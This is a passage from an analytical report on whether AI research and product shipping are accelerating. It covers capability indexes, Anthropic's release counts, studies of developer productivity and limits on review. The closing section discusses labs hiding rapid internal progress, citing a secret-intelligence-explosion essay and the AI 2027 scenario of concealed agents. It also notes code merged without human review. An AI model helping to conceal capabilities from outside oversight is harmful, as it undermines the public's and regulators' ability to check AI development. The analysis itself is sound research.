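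The timing also counts against AI-written code as the cause of the 2024 acceleration. In a comment on the Alignment Forum, Popst argues that the acceleration began at least 18 months before AI coding tools gave researchers much help. He dates that help to models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-Codex, which came out in September 2025. He suspects that labs got a temporary boost from methods that were cheap to expand at first because they had barely used them before. The frontier rose at about the same rate in the ten months after GPT-5 as in the eleven months before it. Better tools may take longer than that to produce better models, but the index shows no effect so far.

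What counts as "compounding" also depends on the scale. Segreto prefers to measure progress by the length of task a model can complete, judged by how long the task takes a person. He says this length doubles about every seven months, while Globaia, an organisation that charts AI trends, says every four. Doubling every four months means an eightfold increase each year. If the ECI rises by 15 points over the same year, each doubling corresponds to 5 points, so a straight line on the ECI already represents exponential growth in task length. Research itself would be accelerating only if the ECI line bent upwards or the doubling time kept getting shorter.

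### What the index could miss

The frontier score includes only the best model, so improvements in weaker models don't change it. In April 2026, DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 149.2. Just over three months later, a new version of its smaller Flash model scored 154.4. This large gain didn't raise the frontier score because both models were well below the record. Falling prices don't affect the score either. According to Tunguz, the six models that handled most of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many labs' models, had about 77% of the frontier's performance at 2.5% of Fable 5's price.

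Benchmarks also favour the kinds of work that labs train for. Epoch AI found an acceleration in three of the four measures of capability it examined. The exception was an index built from WeirdML V2, a coding test that gives models five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on this kind of task, though it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. High scores don't guarantee useful work either. In November Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it expects of employees, including the two at the top of the ECI, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

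The index leaves out most unreleased models, which is a more serious gap for judging the speed of research. Research could be speeding up even while the best released models keep improving at the same rate.

Even a large acceleration would also take months to show. Epoch AI's trend line reaches 168.6 on 26 November 2026, and its 90% prediction interval for a new record-setting model runs from 165.0 to 174.7. If the rate of progress had doubled on 9 June, from about 14 points a year to 28, the frontier would have reached about 175 by 26 November, barely outside that interval. A 40% increase would have taken it to about 171, well inside the interval.

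The most recent figures are near the top of that range, but they are hard to compare with the older ones. Globaia's undated page, which uses Epoch AI's data, lists the frontier at 174. It also lists GPT-4 at 122, about 4 points lower than in the September table. Epoch AI changed the statistical method behind the index on 4 November. The frontier may have sped up during the autumn, or the new method may have spread the scores further apart. Comparing old and new models on the revised scale would help show which explanation is right.

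## How fast do AI labs ship products, and what do the counts measure?

AI labs mostly launch product features, with models making up a small share of releases. People who think AI is speeding up a lab's engineering often cite the number of launches. Anthropic launched more than one a day in early 2026 by some counts, and about one every five days by others that cover some of the same months. The gap is mostly due to different definitions of a release.

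### Anthropic's launches in early 2026

In *Anthropic's Secret Weapon Is Its Manic Productivity*, Olson (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that it launched more than 30 products and features in January, when it had roughly 2,000 employees. Anthropic's *Release notes* for the Claude apps have only six entries for that month, and one announces the removal of two old models. The company must have counted many things it didn't list there.

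Product Compass (2026), a newsletter for product managers, counted 74 Anthropic releases in the 52 days from 1 February. The count came from social media posts by Anthropic's staff rather than from changelogs, which are developers' published lists of the changes in each version of a program. The newsletter attributes 28 releases to Claude Code, 15 to the desktop assistant Cowork, 18 to infrastructure and the API (which other companies' software uses to access Claude), and 13 to models and the core platform. That breakdown doesn't match the newsletter's own list, which labels 48 of the 74 items as Claude Code.

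The list also counts some launches more than once. Claude Sonnet 4.6 appears as a model and again as an option in Claude Code. A faster mode for Opus 4.6 and a feature for drawing charts each appear twice, and a larger context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, appears three times. Counting each launch once reduces the total from 74 to 69, which is still 1.3 a day. A bigger problem is that the list gives the same weight to a flagship model, a command for changing the colour of the prompt box, and a temporary doubling of customers' usage limits.

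A figure of more than 120 features in the first quarter, or one every 18 hours, also circulated. But Linas (2026), who writes a financial technology newsletter, counted 29 distinct product updates from January to May.

| Counter | Period in 2026 | What counts | Total | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, reported by Olson | January | Products and features | More than 30 | About 1 |
| Product Compass | 1 February to 24 March | Anything new that staff announced | 74 | 1.4 |
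| Linas | January to May | Distinct product updates | 29 | 0.2 |
| Anthropic's app release notes | January to March | Entries with their own heading | 20 | 0.2 |

Product Compass counted only Anthropic's releases, though it describes the result as "what a company pulling ahead looks like". Nobody seems to have applied the same rules to OpenAI or Google, so we can't conclude from these figures that Anthropic ships faster than they do. The ranking could easily depend on what is counted. In LM Market Cap's broad count of models, OpenAI was well ahead of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026.

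### Did the pace rise later in the year?

Anthropic's app release notes have 20 entries for the first quarter of 2026, 14 for the second and 18 for the third. Two of those entries record the suspension of Fable 5 in June and its return in July, which a simple count would include as launches.

Claude Code's version numbers show no speed-up either. Version 2.1.0 was out by 7 January, when denysvitali's *Claude 2.1.0* (2026) listed its changes. Anthropic's *Changelog* dates version 2.1.114 to 18 April. Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.210* (2026) dates version 2.1.210 to 14 July, and Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code* dates 2.1.268 to 10 September. The last part of the number therefore rose by about 1.1 a day until mid-July and 1.0 a day after that.

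Version numbers are a crude measure because some versions contain dozens of changes, while version 2.1.114 contains a single crash fix. Anthropic also seems to skip some numbers. The version number rose by 37 between late March and 29 April, but *Claude Code Changelog*, a third-party site, counted only 22 releases in the last four weeks of that period.

The app notes have gaps too. They omit Fable 5.2, although Anthropic's changelog for Claude Code lists it on 9 November. Anthropic published three product announcements on its blog on 12 November, but the notes include only one, a feature that lets Claude join video calls. Anthropic may have launched more this year in places the notes don't cover. Still, neither record shows the sharp rise the most quoted figures might lead people to expect.

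### One month of Claude Code, counted in different ways

Totals for the same month of work on the same program can differ widely. In March 2026, *Claude Code CHANGELOG Viewer* counted every line of Claude Code's changelog, while Product Compass's list included the features the staff thought worth announcing that month.

| What counts as one release | Claude Code in March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Every change in the changelog | 616, by 28 March |
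| Every numbered version | 19, by 28 March |
| Every feature that staff announced | 26, by 24 March |
| Every new product | 0, or 1 if Code Review counts |

The first rule gives about 24 times as many releases as the third. The comparison isn't exact, because the two counts stop four days apart and the staff also announced web and desktop features, which the changelog may leave out. But figures from April give a similar ratio. Anthropic (2026) highlighted five features in its digest for 13 to 17 April, when the changelog was growing by about 141 changes a week. So Anthropic would advertise perhaps one change in 25.

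The changelog lists 109 changes for 3 to 10 November, not counting those in collapsed lists of bug fixes. One adds Fable 5.2, but most are very small, such as changing the words "Upgrade to Max" to "Upgrade to Max or Ultra". The app notes have four entries for the first 12 days of November.

The number of new products depends on what a company decides to call a product. Code Review, which sends several AI agents to look for bugs in a proposed change, could have been a product with its own name and price. Anthropic introduced it as a feature of Claude Code, so the total for March is zero under a strict rule that excludes features.

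The best unit depends on the purpose. The number of changes gives some indication of how busy the programmers are, and the number of new products gives some indication of the company's strategy. To judge whether a lab's engineering has sped up, it is probably best to count features that customers can see, counting each one once however many apps it reaches. It matters even more that one person applies one rule to the whole period. A count that is too high by the same factor every month still shows whether the pace is changing. Comparing one person's 74 with another's 29 doesn't show this, because the two may have counted differently.

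### How Anthropic built Cowork

Cowork is the most cited evidence that AI now builds AI products. The assistant can read, edit and create files in a folder the user chooses. Anthropic had noticed customers using Claude Code for non-programming work, such as planning holidays and making slides, so it built a version for people who don't program.

VentureBeat reports that Anthropic's team built Cowork in about a week and a half. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Cowork was built in under two weeks*, Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, said that Claude Code had generated "pretty much" all of the code. The qualification got lost as the story spread, and thezvi wrote in *Claude Coworks* that Claude Code had written all of it. The claim comes from the team itself, and outsiders can't check it.

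The ten days don't include much earlier work. Felix Rieseberg, the product manager, said that the team had already built some prototypes and explored ideas, and that Claude Code had given them an extensive foundation. Cowork runs on the Claude Agent SDK, which also underlies Claude Code, so the team didn't have to build the part that plans a task, carries out the steps and checks the result. Even so, ten days is quick for a desktop app with its own virtual machine, a sealed-off area that limits what the AI can access.

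Anthropic also launched Cowork well before it was finished. On 12 January it released the app as a research preview for Mac users on its Max plan, which cost $100 to $200 a month. Cherny called it "early and raw". On thezvi, early users reported bugs and trouble with connectors, which link the app to outside services. Cowork couldn't remember anything between sessions, had no projects or sharing, and stopped working if the user closed the app.

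Filling those gaps took much longer than the first build. Cowork reached Windows on 10 February and got projects on 20 March. Anthropic declared it generally available on 9 April, 87 days after the preview. Around June, Anthropic was still adding a way to delete old sessions from the sidebar, and it began bringing Cowork to the web and phones on 7 July. Anthropic may have spent some of the 87 days waiting for feedback, so they don't measure effort. But 87 days is a better estimate of how long customers waited for a finished product than ten days is.

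Releasing Cowork early also raised Anthropic's count. At least ten entries in the app notes between January and September announce Cowork or extend it to new customers, devices and tasks. If the team had worked in private until April and released everything together, customers would have had the same product by then, but most of the Cowork entries up to that date would have been combined into one.

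### How the Claude Code team works

WorkOS, a software company that summarised an interview with Cherny, says that Claude wrote 10–20% of his code in the tool's early days. The share rose, and he eventually uninstalled his code editor after not opening it for a month. He now writes what he calls loops, automated routines that prompt Claude and work out what to build next.

Faster coding moved the delay to other stages. According to Fortune (2026), Cherny said that once Claude Code had removed the bottleneck in writing code, reviewing it became the new constraint. Anthropic responded by having several copies of Claude, each with a different persona, review every pull request (a proposed change to the shared code). A human still approves the result. Cherny says this catches "pretty much every bug", though the changelog still lists many fixes. He also said that one developer had finished a project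 in six days that he estimated would take a human team about a year, though that estimate would be hard to test.

The closest public figure to releases per engineer per day is merged pull requests (proposed changes that the team accepted) per engineer per day. gu-log's *Anthropic's Internal Data* (2026) quotes the company as saying that this number rose by 67% as its engineers took up Claude Code. WorkOS reports a 200% rise while the engineering staff doubled. If the WorkOS figure is right, the whole department was merging six times as many changes as before.

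gu-log treats every merged change as work that reached customers, which goes too far. A merge can be a test, an internal tool or a repair to last week's merge. Anthropic itself called pull requests "an incomplete measure of developer velocity". Cherny's own record shows why. According to Kondratiuk (2026), in *I Read Boris Cherny's 30-Day Claude Code Stat*, he had 259 pull requests in 30 days, which added 40,000 lines of code and removed 38,000. The code therefore grew by only 2,000 lines, or about eight per request. Replacing old code can make a program much better, but most of these changes can't have been new features.

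### What else makes a lab ship faster

Hiring is the most obvious cause, and one of the easiest to check. Anthropic employed about 940 people at the end of 2024 and 5,300 at the end of September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). These figures are fairly reliable because they come from the filing for its share sale. If each employee had produced as much as before, with no help from AI, the company would have shipped more than five times as much. Organisations rarely keep up their output per person as they get large, because people spend more time coordinating. The totals also don't show how many of the new staff build products. Still, anyone claiming that AI caused a fivefold rise in launches would have to account for the similar growth in the workforce.

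*Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (Rai, 2026) reports, citing the same filing, that daily code volume per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. The app notes show no increase close to that size during 2026, but they are too incomplete to rule out a smaller one.

A lab can also ship more by splitting its staff into teams that don't wait for each other. Its release count then rises with the number of teams, even if no team works faster. According to Product Compass, this way of working is what stands out about Anthropic. On 5 February, for example, the company launched Opus 4.6, an add-in for PowerPoint and improvements to its Excel add-in. Outsiders can see how many products a lab is updating at once, but they usually don't know how many people work on each.

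Early previews are easy to spot because companies label them. Of the 25 entries in Anthropic's app notes from 1 July to 12 November, 12 describe something at least partly in beta or research preview. When a lab starts releasing products at an earlier stage, its launches come sooner, which makes it look faster for a while. The change can also raise the count permanently if people count both a product's preview and its finished version.

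Announcing small features separately has a similar effect. In March, Anthropic's staff posted that Claude Code could now repeat a task for up to three days, and about two weeks later they posted that the limit was now seven days. Product Compass counted both. Readers can find such cases by checking the individual posts, but not from the total alone.

Copying rivals saves the time needed to work out what customers want. thezvi mentions that the startup Eigent said Anthropic's Cowork had killed its product, and he expected OpenAI and Google to release their own versions. Launch dates can't prove that a later company copied an earlier one, because both may have learned from similar customers. Anthropic got the idea for Cowork at least partly from watching its own customers, and another company could have come up with something similar the same way.

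### Outages and defects

A lab that ships too quickly may break things. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Anthropic had performance problems with Claude Code, a series of outages and new limits on use during peak hours. But the outages are poor evidence of careless engineering, because demand was growing very fast. *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company had planned for tenfold growth and got 80-fold. Despite the headline, that figure is an annualised rate, equivalent to roughly tripling every quarter (80^0.25 ≈ 3). Growth at that rate can still overload data centres even when the software works well.

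Bugs inflate a count of changelog entries, because each fix adds an entry. Suppose two teams each launch 20 features. The first team's features all work, so its changelog has 20 entries. The second team's features have three bugs each, which it later fixes, so its changelog has 80 entries and it looks four times as productive. Removing a fix can also add an entry. On 4 November Anthropic removed a fix it had made to Claude Code a few versions earlier, and the fix and its removal each got an entry.

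A count of features should therefore leave out fixes. Subtracting fixes or outages from the count wouldn't work well either, since nobody can say how many new features an hour of downtime cancels out. It is more informative to report fixes next to the count, along with the hours of downtime, the growth in use, and the number of recent features the company had to repair or withdraw.

Another option is to count a feature only after it has been generally available for a fixed time, such as 90 days. Cowork would then enter the count on 8 July 2026 instead of 12 January. The disadvantage is that the count would always omit the latest three months, which are usually the ones people argue about.

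## Would AI-written code show up as faster shipping?

AI can write most of a lab's code without the lab releasing products much sooner. People still have to decide what to build, check that it works and get it to customers, and AI has so far helped less with those steps than with writing code. In studies of programmers outside the labs, the amount of code has risen much more than the number of finished products.

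### What the labs' own code figures measure

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. Before Claude Code came out in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic's leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code, and The Decoder used it in the headline *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Anthropic considers 80% conservative because its records miss some of Claude's work and other software generated some of the remaining lines.

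A high share of AI-written code doesn't show that anyone is working faster. If Claude writes 80 of the 100 lines that an engineer would otherwise have typed, the company still has 100 lines. The amount of code each engineer merges is more relevant, and Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. (The document's introduction compares with 2021 to 2025 instead, which changes the baseline because output was already rising in 2025.) Anthropic says the eightfold rise is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because counting lines measures quantity rather than quality.

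If the 45-fold figure in Anthropic's share-sale filing uses the same measure, code volume per engineer rose more than fivefold between the second and third quarters. The app release notes show no increase close to that size.

Staff give lower estimates. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the real gain was somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have thought the question through. In late 2025, 132 Anthropic engineers reported a 50% boost, according to O'Reilly, a technology publisher. The models improved between the two surveys, but the company asked different people, so the results don't establish a trend.

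Outsiders can check a little of this at OpenAI, which develops its coding agent, Codex, in a public repository. Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors and had three AI models estimate how long each merged pull request would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, then used the middle estimate. In the second quarter of 2026, 8.2% of the contributors' working days contained work that would have taken at least 24 hours without AI, up from 1.0% in the last quarter of 2025. Hiring can't explain that rise, because Epoch AI measured it per person per day.

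The estimates are rough, though. For the median pull request, the highest of the three was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI also treats the hours as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something different.

METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) explains that people who get AI change what they work on, so researchers can measure a speed-up on their old tasks, a speed-up on their new ones, or a gain in the value of their work. Cunningham and Whitfill's *Formal Uplift* (2026) places the gain in value between the two speed-ups. As an invented example, suppose an engineer with AI could do an old 40-hour week's work in 32 hours, a speed-up of 1.25. The engineer instead spends the 40 hours on new work that would have taken 200 hours without AI, a speed-up of 5. The week's work is then between 1.25 and 5 times as valuable, and probably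 nearer 1.25 if the new work wasn't worth doing before.

Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. But Anthropic presents it as work nobody would otherwise have done, so it didn't save the company four years.

### Do programmers finish their work sooner?

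The best-known trial of AI coding tools found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). METR ran the trial between February and June 2025 and randomly chose which tasks allowed AI. The tools have changed so much since then that the result is now mainly of historical interest.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. They submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 repositories. METR (2026) reported in February that AI had cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers, making them about 1.22 times as fast, and by 4% for the new ones. The confidence intervals ran from a 38% cut to a 9% increase for the returning developers and from a 15% cut to a 9% increase for the new ones, so both results are consistent with no effect.

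METR doesn't trust these numbers and thinks the true speed-up is probably larger. Many developers now refuse to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour, so the trial is missing some of the people who expect the most from AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had left out some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would otherwise take 20. Others ran several agents at once and couldn't say how long any one task had taken.

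Surveys avoid these problems but depend on people judging their own productivity, which they do badly. In a survey of 349 technical workers that METR published in May 2026, the median reported change in the value of their work was 1.4 to 2 times. METR said there were reasons to doubt that the effect was so large.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies 802 developers at one mid-sized software firm, using 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The firm paid for the tools and set no limit on their use. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

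AI probably caused only part of that rise. The developers began using AI at different times, so He and colleagues could compare the change in each one's output after adoption with the change in coworkers' output over the same months. Their preferred estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two other methods, which compared adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted AI, gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a benefit that grows with use.

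The increase looks like real work rather than the same work cut into smaller pieces to meet the target. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and work on new features rose slightly faster than the total. However, the study doesn't measure what the added code was worth to customers.

By the end, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored, similar to the share Anthropic reports for its own code. A lab could therefore truthfully say that AI writes nearly all its code even if its engineers complete about twice as many changes as before and AI is responsible for perhaps half of the increase. AI labs may do better than this company because they have a lot of new code, and the gain was 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but only 12% in older ones. But the company was already a favourable case, and He and colleagues consider its results closer to an upper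 bound than an average.

### From code to releases to users

The largest study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), follows the work further, through to public release. Demirer, Musolff and Yang used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, then compared the two 21 to 30 weeks later.

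They did this for three kinds of tool: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that write code while the developer watches; and agents that work alone until they finish. The table gives the combined effect of all three as a multiple of the level without AI. A commit is a saved bundle of changes, and a release is a version packaged for people to use.

| What the study counted | Multiple of the level without AI |
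|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits therefore rose by 180% and releases by 30%. The release figure leaves out agents that work alone, because they can't release software. Among just the Claude Code users, commits tripled, but releases rose by only 29%.

People may adopt a new tool just as they start a busy project, which would make any tool look useful. Demirer and colleagues tested this with GitHub Pro, a paid subscription with no AI features at the time. Its buyers became much more active for a few weeks and then returned to normal. Users of Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software, kept a gain of 23%. Both effects are far smaller than the 109% rise in commits from agents that developers supervise, but not so small compared with the 30% rise in releases, so the release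 figure is less certain than the commit figure.

The researchers explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage, from files up to releases, combines the output of the stage before with human effort. They fitted it to the autocomplete results. If human effort stays fixed, a gain G at one stage becomes this gain at the next:

gain at the next stage = (0.75 × G⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

If AI supplied unlimited code, G would be infinite, the first term would disappear, and the number of files would rise to 1.59 times its old level. Putting 1.59 back into the formula gives 1.32 for commits, and repeating the step gives 1.20 for pull requests, 1.14 for projects and 1.09 for releases. So even unlimited code would produce only about 9% more releases, close to the 10% that the study measured for autocomplete. Agents have done better because they also help with later stages, such as preparing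 pull requests. If AI takes over more of those stages, the difference between growth in code and growth in releases should narrow.

Demirer and colleagues then checked whether the public was getting more software. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. After years of decline, new Android apps recovered from about 42,000 a month to 60,000. Chrome browser extensions more than doubled from their 2023 level, while SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration.

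People didn't use more new software as a result. The researchers added up the downloads (or ratings, for iPhone apps) that each month's new apps received in their first three months, and the totals stayed flat or fell. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have the time to find them. A lab with hundreds of millions of users can more easily draw attention to a new feature, so the usage figures probably apply less to labs than the release figures do.

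### Why faster coding gives a smaller gain

Amdahl's law, a formula from computing, gives the overall speed-up when only part of a job gets faster:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that got faster, and s is how many times faster that part became. Suppose a product takes 100 days to ship, including 30 days of coding. If coding becomes ten times faster, it takes 3 days and the product ships in 73, which is 1.37 times faster. If coding becomes instant, the product still takes 70 days, which is 1.43 times faster.

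| Share of the time that AI speeds up | That part twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| Two thirds | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 10 |

To ship three times as fast, a lab must therefore speed up at least two thirds of its work, even if that part becomes instant. If that part becomes only ten times faster, the share rises to about 74%. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's researchers reported would require AI to speed up at least three quarters of their work.

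Better coding models also save less and less time once coding is fast. In the 100-day example, making coding ten times faster saves 27 days, and another tenfold speed-up saves only 2.7 more. A lab's models could therefore improve enormously at programming while its launch dates hardly change.

### Running many projects at once

The formula describes how long one product takes, but a lab can work on many at once. In the 100-day example, suppose an engineer spends 30 days coding, 10 days on decisions and review, and the other 60 waiting for test results, user feedback and approvals. The engineer can start another project while waiting. Each project takes 40 days of the engineer's own time, so the engineer can finish about 10 projects in 400 working days.

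If AI cuts the coding to 3 days, each project takes 13 days of the engineer's time, so the engineer can finish about 31 projects. The lab ships about three times as many products, although each one still takes 73 days from start to launch. Amdahl's formula still applies, but to the engineer's working time, three-quarters of which used to be coding.

The next limit is human review. Even if coding were instant, the engineer couldn't finish more than 40 projects, because each would still need 10 days of review. If AI-written code takes twice as long to review and coding is ten times faster, each project takes 23 days, 3 for coding and 20 for review. The engineer then finishes 17 projects, 1.7 times as many as before.

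The company that He and colleagues studied ran into this limit. Its pull requests rose to 3.1 times the earlier level while its human reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. By the end, humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from about 39%. AI reviewers covered 84%, up from 19%. The share of changes the company had to reverse stayed about the same, which is mildly reassuring, though that measure wouldn't detect code that works now but is hard to maintain.

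Review is also a bottleneck at Anthropic. The company tested its AI reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

Some AI developers let a lot of code through without a second person reviewing it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public repositories from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically 8 percentage points lower. For contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", presumably because they run many agents, the rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so AI can't account for the whole gap between them and other contributors.

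A lab's gain from parallel work therefore depends partly on how much unreviewed code it will accept. Two labs could use the same model and ship at very different rates because one accepts more unreviewed code than the other.

### Does automated engineering mean automated research?

A lab could automate most of its product engineering and still need people to do its research. Anthropic describes engineering as writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training, and research as choosing experiments, interpreting the results and deciding which ideas to try next. An engineer adding a button to an app knows what it should do and can test it within minutes. A researcher's idea for a better training method may take weeks of computing to test, however fast the code is written, and the result may be hard to interpret.

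Claude does very well at research tasks with a clear target. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about a 52-fold speed-up by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. These speed-ups depend on how inefficient the original code was, and Anthropic warns against reading them as real-world gains in training speed.

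In another experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 of computing. Two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models.

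Evidence on judgement is weaker. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Researchers don't know in advance which kind of moment they are in, so the first result alone makes Claude's judgement look better than it is.

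OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. OpenAI says it now has an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote. Experiments per researcher reached a record high, though OpenAI had much more computing power by then, which could explain part of the increase.

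OpenAI says that its agents' success rates on researchers' tasks generally rose between January and July. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), Ramez Naam, who writes about technology trends, reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. A flat success rate wouldn't prove that the agents had stopped improving, because researchers may give them harder work as they come to trust them. OpenAI partly accounts for this by grouping tasks by how long they would take a person. But it relies on an AI classifier to judge success, so the reported rise isn't conclusive either.

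An AI that can handle longer tasks doesn't necessarily speed up research proportionally. METR (2026) points out that an AI that can handle tasks twice as long may need half as many interventions, but each one may take longer because the AI fails in more complicated ways.

Anthropic has published the most direct measure of AI R&D automation. In September 2026 it said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI R&D in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. It used its own models to rate the work. Despite this rise, Anthropic has found no sustained twofold acceleration.

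Amdahl's formula shows that the two findings are compatible, because an AI can lead a quarter of the research without coming close to doubling its speed. If the 26% used to take 26% of the time and now took none, the whole would be only 1.35 times faster (1 ÷ 0.74). To double the overall pace, Anthropic would also have to make the other 74% about one and a half times faster. This is only a rough check, since a share of work isn't necessarily a share of time.

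*Four views of AI automation*, a forum post written with the models of 2025 in mind, argues that acceleration should be judged across a whole lab, because a lab can put its gains straight back into its own work. The post says no public studies have done this. Anthropic and OpenAI have since published figures about themselves, but a lab's count of agent hours or AI-led work doesn't show how much sooner its next model will be ready.

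Academic research, which outsiders can examine, shows little sign of speeding up. In *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026), Brand found that the number of papers in a large public archive's main AI category had more than quadrupled in recent years, but most other fields had sped up only slightly. Papers didn't contain more theorems or figures, and GPT-5.4 found at least as many errors in recent mathematical proofs as in older ones. Labs have better models and far more computing power than most academics, so their research may have sped up even if academic research hasn't.

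### What would be hard to explain without AI?

The most convincing pattern would be a large and lasting rise in finished features per engineer, such as a tripling after a year, across several products and in features that customers use. Measuring per engineer rules out hiring as the cause, and counting only finished features excludes early previews, such as the first version of Cowork. A backlog couldn't explain a lasting rise because it would run out within a few months. A reorganisation could still explain some of the rise, but probably not a tripling. The growing number of days on which one Codex contributor does more than 24 hours' worth of work is already evidence of this kind, although it depends on AI judges.

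A lab that shows no such rise may still be using AI for most of its engineering. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a lab with heavily automated engineering has a 10% chance of tripling its finished features per engineer within a year, because review and other bottlenecks usually prevent it, and that a lab without much automation has a 0.5% chance. Seeing the tripling would multiply the odds of heavy automation by 20 (0.1 ÷ 0.005). Not seeing it would multiply them by about 0.90 (0.9 ÷ 0.995), so someone who started at even odds would end at about 0.9 to 1.

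Smaller gains are easy to miss in public records. A 37% rise, as in the coding example, would take a quarter with 18 entries in Anthropic's app release notes to about 25. Ordinary variation already moved the quarterly total between 14 and 20 in 2026. Engineers may also spend the saved time on internal tools, old bugs or the next model, none of which customers would see as a launch.

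## Could a lab speed up in secret while its releases looked normal?

A lab could use all its gains from AI to build its next model rather than to improve its products. It would use its best model for research and sell weaker ones on the usual schedule, so outsiders would see releases at about the same pace as the year before. Releases would look normal for a few months even if the lab was hiding nothing, because customers always get a model some time after the lab's own staff. To keep them looking normal for a year, the lab would have to hold back more and more of its progress. In 2026 Anthropic probably did speed up by more than its releases showed, but outsiders found out about it, largely because the company let them.

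A 2025 forum essay on secret intelligence explosions describes a scenario in which a small team of scientists at a lab directs thousands of AI workers. AI takes over the work of many junior researchers, and the lab moves them to other teams so that nobody notices a sudden exodus. The lab keeps selling less capable models, which are cheaper to run and need less protection from theft. The author thinks a secret explosion is somewhat unlikely but plausible enough to worry about.

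AI 2027, a fictional forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, tells a similar story month by month. An invented company, OpenBrain, builds a series of AI agents to do its research. In July 2027 it releases Agent-3-mini, a cheaper version of a model it has used since March. By September it has the much stronger Agent-4, which the public learns about through a leak in October. The delays last only a few months, but by then research is moving so fast that a few months make a big difference.

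In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) worries that the leading labs will stop releasing anything close to the models they use for research, and he proposes a rule to prevent it. He expects public models to fall further behind internal ones in capability even if the delay before each release stays the same, and he suspects that the delay will grow too.

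### Pace times delay

The first part of Patel's argument is simple arithmetic:

gap = pace × delay

Pace is how fast the lab's best internal model is improving, and delay is how long the public waits for a model that good. If the lab gains 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index and the delay is four months, the gap between its best internal and public models is 5 points. If research becomes three times as fast and the delay stays at four months, the gap grows to 15 points, which used to be a full year of progress.

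Suppose a lab releases a model every two months, four months after finishing it, and each release usually adds 2.5 points. On 1 January its research becomes three times as fast. The lab can then keep the four-month delay, or it can release weaker versions of its models so that each release still adds 2.5 points.

| Date | Best internal model | On sale, if the delay stays at four months | Gap | On sale, if jumps stay at 2.5 points | Gap |
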